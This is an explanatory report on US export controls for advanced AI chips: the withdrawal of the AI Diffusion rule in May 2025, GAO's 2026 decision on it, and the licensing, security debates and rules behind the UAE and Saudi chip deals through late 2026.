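# The Gulf AI chip deals of May 2025 and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule

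## How US chip controls applied to the Gulf, and what changed in May 2025

In May 2025 the United States changed its policy on who may buy its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a regulation issued in the last days of the Biden administration that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. President Donald Trump was touring the Gulf that week. Nvidia, AMD and other American companies announced chip sales to Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had just launched. Trump announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati AI group G42 is building.

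Sellers already needed permission to send these chips to either country before the rule existed, and they still needed it after Commerce dropped the rule. The timing suggests that Washington lifted the caps so that the deals could go ahead, but whether that is right depends partly on these permission requirements.

### Licenses, chips and the Gulf before 2025

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given place or buyer, and the seller must obtain it before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issues the licenses for AI chips. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the power over exports to the president, who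 exercises it mainly through Commerce. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items and investigates violations. The controls also cover chips made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan.

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it required a license for sales to China. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to most countries on three BIS lists, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise US concerns about missile technology, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The change took effect on November 17, 2023 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From then on, sellers needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia,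 though there was no published limit on quantity.

Whether a chip needs a license depends on a measure of its power, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count it as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

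Nvidia rates the main server version of its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. BIS disregards the higher speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. The strictest controls on data center chips start at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area is high enough.

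### What the AI Diffusion rule would have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 15, 2025, with a main compliance date of May 15. The rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced AI models requires large clusters of these chips, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought the chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. The rule also added a control on the weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

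Commentators described three tiers of countries. Eighteen close US allies and partners, including Australia and the United Kingdom, could keep buying chips with little more than a certificate. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. All other countries fell into a middle tier, which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia as well as Poland, Switzerland and Israel.

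BIS capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It would generally approve license applications up to the cap and refuse those beyond it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and neither did chips that had since failed or left the country. Because BIS measured the cap in computing power, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so the cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them. A government could have obtained up to twice the cap, 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. BIS reserved a place in the regulations to list such countries but named none.

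Several kinds of sale, including small orders, did not count toward the country cap. A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, unless it or its parent was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The seller had to ship directly and send BIS a certificate from the buyer, and all subsidiaries of one parent shared the allowance.

Validated end users could receive much larger quantities of chips. These are data center operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion rule created national and universal versions of it. Chips shipped under either version would not count toward the country cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

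Each national validated end user would have had its own allowance in a single country. The allowance would have risen from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (equivalent to 40,000 H100s) to 1.58 billion by the end of that year (100,000 H100s) and 5.06 billion in 2027 (320,000 H100s). BIS chose these figures to keep each company about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could have held the status in the same country, so two in the UAE could together have run the equivalent of 640,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the chips allowed under the country cap.

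G42 and Humain could both have applied, but the conditions were demanding. An applicant had to have no ties to military end users, as the regulations define them, and to have stopped relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. It had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could prove the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. It needed permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in the country. Most importantly, its government needed an arrangement with Washington, although the drafting is loose on this point. The security guidelines make the arrangement a condition of eligibility, while the application procedure provides only that Washington "may" seek assurances first.

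Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could have held universal status, which excluded Gulf companies. One approval would have covered data centers almost anywhere, within limits BIS set on how the company distributed its computing power. A company could have placed at most 25% of that power outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country outside it. A US company would also have had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. BIS required both the owner and the operator of the chips to hold universal status, so the company would have had to run them itself or hire another company with that status. It could not have used this route for chips that G42 operated on its behalf.

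| Route to chips in the Gulf | Gulf company | US cloud company | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Yes | Yes | 26.9 million TPP a year per parent company | 1,700 |
| License under the country cap | Yes | Yes | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 |
| License after government assurances | Yes | Yes | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country through 2027 | 100,000 |
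| National validated end user | Yes, with a government arrangement | Yes | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.06 billion, per company in each country | 40,000 to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | No | Yes | 7% of the company's computing power in each country | Varies |

The difference was sharper for model weights. A company from the allied group could have stored the weights of the most advanced closed models at a secure site in the Gulf under a license exception, while a Gulf company would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS put no new restriction on using such models over the internet.

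### What Commerce did on May 13, 2025

Two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It planned to repeal the rule through a notice in the Federal Register and issue a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recorded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce gave no timeline for the replacement and did not indicate what it would contain, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

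Commerce's May 2025 press release did not repeal the AI Diffusion rule. GAO found that the release described the rescission as "announced" on the web page but "initiated" in the PDF. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

Gulf buyers therefore no longer faced the caps but still needed the licenses required since 2023. This is not obvious from the regulations. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion rule, it merged the older requirement for the strongest chips into the new worldwide one, so the wording that had singled out the Gulf's country group no longer applied to those chips. The older requirement survived because BIS interpreted its non-enforcement policy as covering only what the rule had added. Consistent with that reading, Commerce continued to decide license applications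 for chips bound for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Gulf buyers also lost two advantages that the rule would have given them, a presumption of approval up to a known quantity and the ability to place small orders without a license. GAO counted the new license exceptions among the provisions that Commerce had set aside. As in 2024, officials would decide case by case how many chips a Gulf country gets, and they could approve far more than 50,000 H100s for one country or none.

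### The GAO decision and the rule's status since

Commerce had used a press release to change how it treated the AI Diffusion rule, which applied worldwide. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act allowed this. The 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to cancel the rule.

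Commerce replied in January 2026 that the press release was not a rule in this sense. It argued that the release was a first step, not a final action, under the test courts apply when someone sues an agency, and that Commerce had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. Commerce cited the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings, which GAO had earlier found exempt from the act.

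GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, almost a year after the press release. It agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was unfinished and so not yet open to review, but disagreed about the instruction not to enforce the rule. That instruction applied to every exporter from the day it was announced, and Commerce could point to no draft, comment period or other pending step that made it provisional. GAO also rejected the comparison with border enforcement, because the Justice Department had changed how it used its prosecutors while the law on entry stayed the same, whereas Commerce was acting as if the AI Diffusion rule no longer existed. GAO took Commerce's own statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as evidence that the policy altered the rights of parties outside the agency. It concluded that Commerce should have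 submitted the policy to Congress first.

GAO's reasoning is persuasive, but its opinions do not bind Commerce, and this one did not restore the caps. Congress could in principle restore them by passing a resolution against the non-enforcement policy, but the president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override a veto.

BIS was still applying the policy less than three weeks later, when it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. Exporters had asked about another requirement from 2023, which covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. BIS had folded that into the worldwide requirement as well, and a year after the press release some sellers were unsure whether it still applied in countries that had needed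 no license before 2025. BIS said it did, so a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license for these chips anywhere outside the United States, although genuine data center operators may keep using chips they already have until BIS tells them otherwise. The guidance did not change the position of G42 or Humain. It supports the narrow reading of the non-enforcement policy, because BIS treated the requirement as being in doubt only for destinations that had not needed a license before the rule.

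Commerce reportedly withdrew a draft replacement from White House review in March 2026, and GAO knew of no formal step toward repeal when it issued its decision in May. An unofficial copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile, dated August 26, 2026, still contained the old text. It included instructions for exporters to a country with a TPP allocation to calculate their totals country by country, and the security conditions for validated end users in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

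Commerce has meanwhile amended the regulations piece by piece. In a rule of January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revised a paragraph from the AI Diffusion rule to allow case-by-case review of some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200. In July it added a list of entities in the UAE that may receive AI chips without a license.

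## What the UAE and Saudi deals promised, and the security objections to them

Trump began his Gulf trip on May 13, 2025, in Riyadh, where Humain announced agreements with American suppliers. He then went to Qatar and, on May 15, to Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for cooperation and on the G42 campus. The best-known figure from that week, 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, came from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters and appeared in none of the official announcements.

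### The UAE framework and campus

According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the 5-gigawatt campus will cover 10 square miles and start with 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 will run the campus with several American companies, using gas, solar and nuclear power. Commerce said the computing power was reserved for US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and other approved cloud providers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers.

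The framework behind the campus commits Washington to little. In the US Commerce Department's published text, the United States promises to "facilitate" cooperation, including the first 1-gigawatt data center, which must meet US security standards. The two governments also agreed to set up a working group within 30 days. The UAE promised more. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promises to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promises to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology.

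These official statements set no chip quota. Reuters noted at the time that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to advanced chips (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, published by KSL).

Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported for Bloomberg that the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 top chips a year through 2027. A fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Reuters gave the same figures two days later, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), and added that the arrangement might last until 2030. Its sources also said G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. Both news agencies stressed that the terms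 could still change.

One of Reuters's sources said that a working group would decide later which chips counted as advanced, and the deal's scale depends heavily on that definition. G42's one-fifth share would come to 300,000 chips over three years. Bloomberg's sources put G42's purchases at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, or between 3.3 and 5 H100s per chip. Nvidia's B200 is worth only about 2.3 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), so the estimate makes sense only if G42 bought many later, faster chips. The same sources said the total was about four times what the AI Diffusion rule would have allowed G42. That is consistent with the rule's 2027 ceiling of 320,000 H100s for one national validated end user. The total would be 20 to 30 times the country cap of 50,000 H100s.

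The following week, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, the first large project on the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, with 200 megawatts expected to go live in 2026, and Emirati investment in OpenAI's data centers in the United States. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a notice on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, Cisco would provide networking and security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank would also participate. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reported that Cisco joined through a memorandum of understanding, so its role began as a statement of intent.

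### Humain's agreements with American companies

Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain on May 12, the day before Trump arrived, according to *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025). The Public Investment Fund, which invests the kingdom's oil profits, owns Humain. The company is meant to build data centers, sell cloud computing and develop AI models, with a focus on Arabic.

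The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), the official summary of the Saudi deals, lists a plan by the Saudi company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States, and a commitment by DataVolt, Google, Oracle, AMD and others to invest $80 billion in technology in both countries. It does not mention Humain or Nvidia and gives no chip figures. Humain's own terms are in its press releases with Nvidia (2025), AMD (2025), Amazon and Qualcomm (2025).

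| Partner | What the companies announced | Form of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 18,000 GB300 chips first, then "several hundred thousand" chips and up to 500 megawatts over five years | Partnership, with no price or delivery date |
| AMD | Up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts over five years | Agreement to invest jointly |
| Amazon | More than $5 billion for an "AI Zone" with Amazon's servers and cloud services | Plan to invest |
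| Qualcomm | Data centers using Qualcomm's processors, and a chip design center | Memorandum of understanding |

None of the four companies published a binding purchase order. The closest thing to one was the plan for 18,000 Nvidia chips, which the research firm SemiAnalysis called an order, with deployment to begin in 2026 (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*). Nvidia called the chips only the first phase of deployment. AMD said that initial work was already under way and that it expected substantial capacity by early 2026. In November, however, AMD (2025) said that a joint venture with Humain and Cisco would begin operating in 2026, with a first phase of 100 megawatts. AMD had also listed export licensing among the risks to its plans.

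The Saudi deal left more decisions to the buyer than the UAE deal did. The US and UAE governments tied the UAE campus to matching investment in the United States, and American companies would reportedly receive four-fifths of the chips. In Saudi Arabia, Humain would build its own data centers with chips from Nvidia and AMD, and the published terms included no matching requirement. Washington could still set conditions through the export licenses. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV reported that both countries' accords contained general language barring Chinese firms from the chips.

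Even in the UAE, the extent of American companies' control was not settled. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own the whole cluster and rent most of it to them. Companies have less control over machines they rent than over machines they own, so the four-fifths share is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

### Diversion of chips to China

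Diversion means physically moving chips to a buyer or country that Washington has not authorized. G42 attracted much of the suspicion about it. Its shareholders include the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company had long-standing ties to Huawei, the Chinese company whose chips are the main rival to Nvidia's. Under American pressure, G42 began removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments, and it agreed to divest from Huawei so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Microsoft gained a seat on G42's board, and the two companies said security assurances backed the deal.

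Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials nevertheless doubted G42 would break with China entirely. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for verifiable safeguards before any further agreements. Another reason for concern was that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate in the UAE. A source had also told Reuters in February 2025 that organized smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

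The Trump administration was divided over the deals. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV and based on interviews with nearly a dozen people, reported that some senior officials wanted to delay the announcements until the deals contained legally binding protections. They were wary of David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who was helping to lead the talks. Saudi negotiators had suggested that they might install American chips in buildings that also contained Huawei hardware. The American delegation refused, but Sacks later suggested that the team at least evaluate the idea. Some colleagues took this as a purely technical suggestion, and others as disregard for an obvious risk. Sacks had also been open to a factory in the UAE run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The final accords included neither proposal.

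Sacks replied publicly that diversion was easy to prevent, because an inspector could count a data center's server racks. This is partly right for large sites. Nvidia's main GB300 product is a rack of 72 chips that weighs more than a ton, so Humain's first 18,000 chips would fill 250 racks, which one person could count in a day. But a count does not show that the racks still contain the original chips. Patel and colleagues thought the fear of diversion was "overplayed", since American companies and their close partners would run most of the capacity. They still wanted unannounced inspections, because anyone with physical access to a chip can fake the location data its software reports.

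In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments. These measures would make it hard to remove large numbers of chips from the campus unnoticed, and a few big sites are easier to audit than many small buyers.

In May 2025, however, Washington and Abu Dhabi had left the detailed rules to the working group, and nobody had written them yet. The group did not hold its first interagency meeting until March 26, 2026, according to Geo News' *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*. Commerce had approved chip sales to G42 and Humain four months earlier, as Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported, and had attached its own security and reporting requirements.

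### Remote access by Chinese customers

A Chinese company can benefit from a chip without possessing it by renting computing power in Abu Dhabi over a network, training a model there and downloading the result. Every chip would stay in its rack, so Sacks's inspector would find nothing wrong.

The published terms gave little detail on remote access. The American and Emirati governments said they would strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which require a cloud provider to establish who is renting its machines, but the Commerce Department's release did not mention China. Bloomberg's sources said the UAE accord also contained a provision against remote access by Chinese AI companies. As with diversion, the working group would have to settle the details.

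Identity checks can fail when a customer hides behind another company. Patel and colleagues, who favored the deals, cited Huawei, which by their account obtained most of the silicon for its AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary. They recommended strict checks on any customer renting more than a set amount of computing power. They also warned that an intruder could copy the weights of American models running in the Gulf without moving any hardware, since an advanced model's weights take up only a few terabytes. To guard against this, they proposed isolated storage, limits on how fast data can leave the building, and staff screening.

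Other analysts doubted that Chinese customers should be banned completely. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wanted to stop Chinese customers from using exported chips to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work, but would have let them keep buying ordinary cloud services. They argued that the United States benefits when Chinese companies depend on foreign clouds, and that cutting them off would further divide the internet. Their rule is harder to enforce than a ban because the provider has to know what its customers are doing as well as who they are. The two analysts acknowledged that American cloud companies have limited knowledge of how customers use their chips.

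Remote access was the more serious of the two worries about China because a customer hiding its identity may leave no visible trace, while auditors can notice a missing rack. Neither government had explained publicly how it would detect such customers.

### Computing power under foreign governments

Even if no chip went missing and every customer was genuine, the machines would be in countries that Washington does not govern. How much this matters depends on the scale. Just Security put the campus's potential at up to 2.5 million B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then. The estimate follows from dividing the site's power by the power needed for each chip:

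5,000,000,000 watts ÷ 2,000 watts per chip = 2,500,000 chips

A B200 draws about 1,000 watts at full load. The other 1,000 watts cover its share of the ordinary processors, networking, cooling and electrical losses. The result is an upper limit because it assumes G42 builds all 5 gigawatts and fills the site with B200s. Later chips draw more power, so fewer would fit, although each would do more work. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would support about 100,000 chips. Humain's 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems would support about 250,000, which is consistent with "several hundred thousand". The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would fill the campus in five years.

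In May 2025 the largest AI data center in the world, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips. An unnamed administration official said the G42 deal could put the most powerful AI training site of 2029 in the UAE. Vice President JD Vance had promised in February that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. Humain's first 18,000 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, fell in that range. In their view, more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course to build frontier data centers, and more than a million for one company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. G42's reported share was above that level, so by their thresholds the unpublished Emirati quota mattered far more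 than anything Humain had announced.

Supporters replied that the deals would also add to American computing power. Patel and colleagues argued that the US electricity grid was running short of capacity for data centers, while the Gulf had energy and cheap capital, some of which would pay for construction in America. The UAE's promise to match its own data centers with American ones supports this argument, but financing counts as well as building, so the UAE could meet the promise by funding projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The Gulf also has no clear cost advantage. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a study of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site, found similar total costs in the UAE and the United States, though its estimates were provisional.

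Washington would also keep some control after delivery. AI chips last three to five years, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted, so a government that broke its promises would risk losing the next generation. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, worried that once the Gulf states no longer needed the United States, they could become more willing to defy it, or even seize the machines, if AI came to matter enough to them. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region and the Gulf states to keep hedging between Washington and Beijing.

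Sacks's main argument was that countries denied access to American chips would buy Chinese ones. That may be true in the long run, but in 2025 China had few to sell. Just Security cited estimates that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips that year, all less advanced than Nvidia's best and probably too few even to meet Chinese demand. The first planned deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Patel and colleagues supported the deals but agreed that Huawei could not yet supply foreign buyers. The Gulf states therefore had no comparable alternative that May, so the United States could probably have insisted on detailed security terms before announcing the deals.

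## What had been licensed, shipped and built by December 2026

### The first licenses

Commerce licensed few chips for the Gulf projects in the summer of 2025. According to Bloomberg, it approved Nvidia sales to the UAE under the May agreement only after Abu Dhabi had made concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. In early September G42 was also still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over capacity on the campus and had no agreements with them, a person close to the talks told Semafor (*Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, 2025).

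The early approvals went to only some companies and reportedly left out G42. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the protocols to own the most advanced chips and house them safely.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had already let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country. The A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. In September the Commerce Department had approved licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft would receive as GB300s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the September licenses covered the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s, well under the 50,000 that the AI Diffusion rule's country cap would have allowed.

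G42 and Humain waited for export licenses until November 19, 2025, when Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Commerce authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to each company a few hours later. Each GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each allowance equals about 88,000 H100s. That is more than the country cap, but close to the AI Diffusion rule's end-2025 limit of 100,000 for one national validated end user.

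The 35,000 GB300s are also far fewer than the campus needs. At about 2,000 watts per chip, they would use 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. To fill the rest, G42 needed further approvals or partners with their own licenses.

Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to the November approvals but gave no details. Some of G42's commitments became public in February 2026, when the company announced a framework for controlling the American chips in its data centers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 would build a "common operating picture". American officials could use it to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei,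 then let Washington watch its data centres*.

This addresses the remote-access problem better than counting racks does. But G42 itself is building the system, and Helberg's account doesn't make clear whether American officials can check the customer data independently.

Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said that the UAE has received a "first batch of advanced chips", but he gave no number and did not name the recipient. His statement appears on an undated UAE Embassy page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online.

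### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced case-by-case licensing for the largest Emirati projects with a list of approved recipients. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, also removed the UAE from Country Group D:4, the missile-technology group that had brought it under the chip controls in 2023, and from D:3, a similar group for chemical and biological items. It added the UAE to Group A:5, alongside India, South Korea and many European states.

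On its own, this move would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS enforces that requirement only for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE separately. It added the UAE by name to the regulation for less powerful AI chips, and announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE for the most powerful ones. That worldwide requirement is part of the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS otherwise declines to enforce.

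The exceptions are in the approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740. A seller needs no license if the final recipient and every end user are listed there as approved for AI chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
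| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to review license applications favorably |
| Other companies | No | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The government agencies and the eight American companies, but not G42 and Core42, also qualify for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military and dual-use goods. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that has done business with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, still needs a license for its shipments because the promise of favorable review appears only in the rule's introduction.

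Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses, has no role in the procedure. Some of its officials had doubted that G42 had broken with China.

BIS set no limit on the number of chips a listed company may receive, so until April 2027 G42 can buy as many as it can afford and Nvidia is willing to sell it. The rule does not include the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year or any terms for customers who rent the chips remotely.

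Several lawyers objected to press descriptions of this as license-free trade. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) argues that the rule widens access to exceptions without removing the underlying controls, and that BIS must still approve recipients by name. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that this approval does not override separate controls on dangerous end uses and end users. A seller still breaks the law by supplying chips to an approved company that it knows will pass them on to a prohibited buyer.

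The lawyers are right about the UAE as a country, but "license-free" is closer to the truth for the campus, because the list includes its builder, G42, along with OpenAI, Oracle and all five companies that were negotiating for space in September 2025. Freifeld (2026) accurately reported in the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licenses for AI chips.

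Washington gave the Iran war as one of its reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. It also linked the chip approvals to the May 2025 framework and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, had approached the White House directly after the war began. The war helps explain the timing and the military parts of the rule, but the chip approvals also carried out plans that were more than a year old.

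### G42's search for American owners

The expiry date puts pressure on G42 to change its ownership. BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define "U.S. companies." The term could mean companies with a U.S. headquarters, U.S. incorporation or a majority of American shareholders. The rule's text is also stricter than BIS's explanation, because the approval lapses automatically unless BIS acts, even if G42 has become a U.S. company by then.

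Two American firms, Microsoft and Silver Lake, own shares in G42. In July 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling more shares to American investors. According to TNW, Bloomberg later reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

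BIS can amend the list whenever it chooses, so TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership is attractive because it would never need renewing. A majority shareholding also would not settle who controls G42 in practice, because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

### Humain's plans and Saudi Arabia's license status

Saudi Arabia received no rule comparable to the UAE's. BIS left it in Group D:4 and said in July that it was still enforcing the chip license requirement for that group, so Humain needs a license for its Nvidia chips. No later change for the kingdom is known. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states. The firm also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion rule and would work on other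 rules instead.

Humain has announced plans to buy far more chips than it is known to have authorization for. On the day of the November 2025 approval, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that this was a maximum over three years and included chips for sites in the United States, where Humain would need no export license. The 35,000 chips that Commerce authorized are about 6% of the total. Humain and Elon Musk's xAI also announced a data center of at least 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, with xAI as a partner in the 18,000-chip cluster from the May deal.

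The next program, which Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, was much smaller. It covered about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If these chips are in addition to the original 18,000, the total of 45,000 exceeds the November 2025 authorization, so Humain or its customer would need further licenses.

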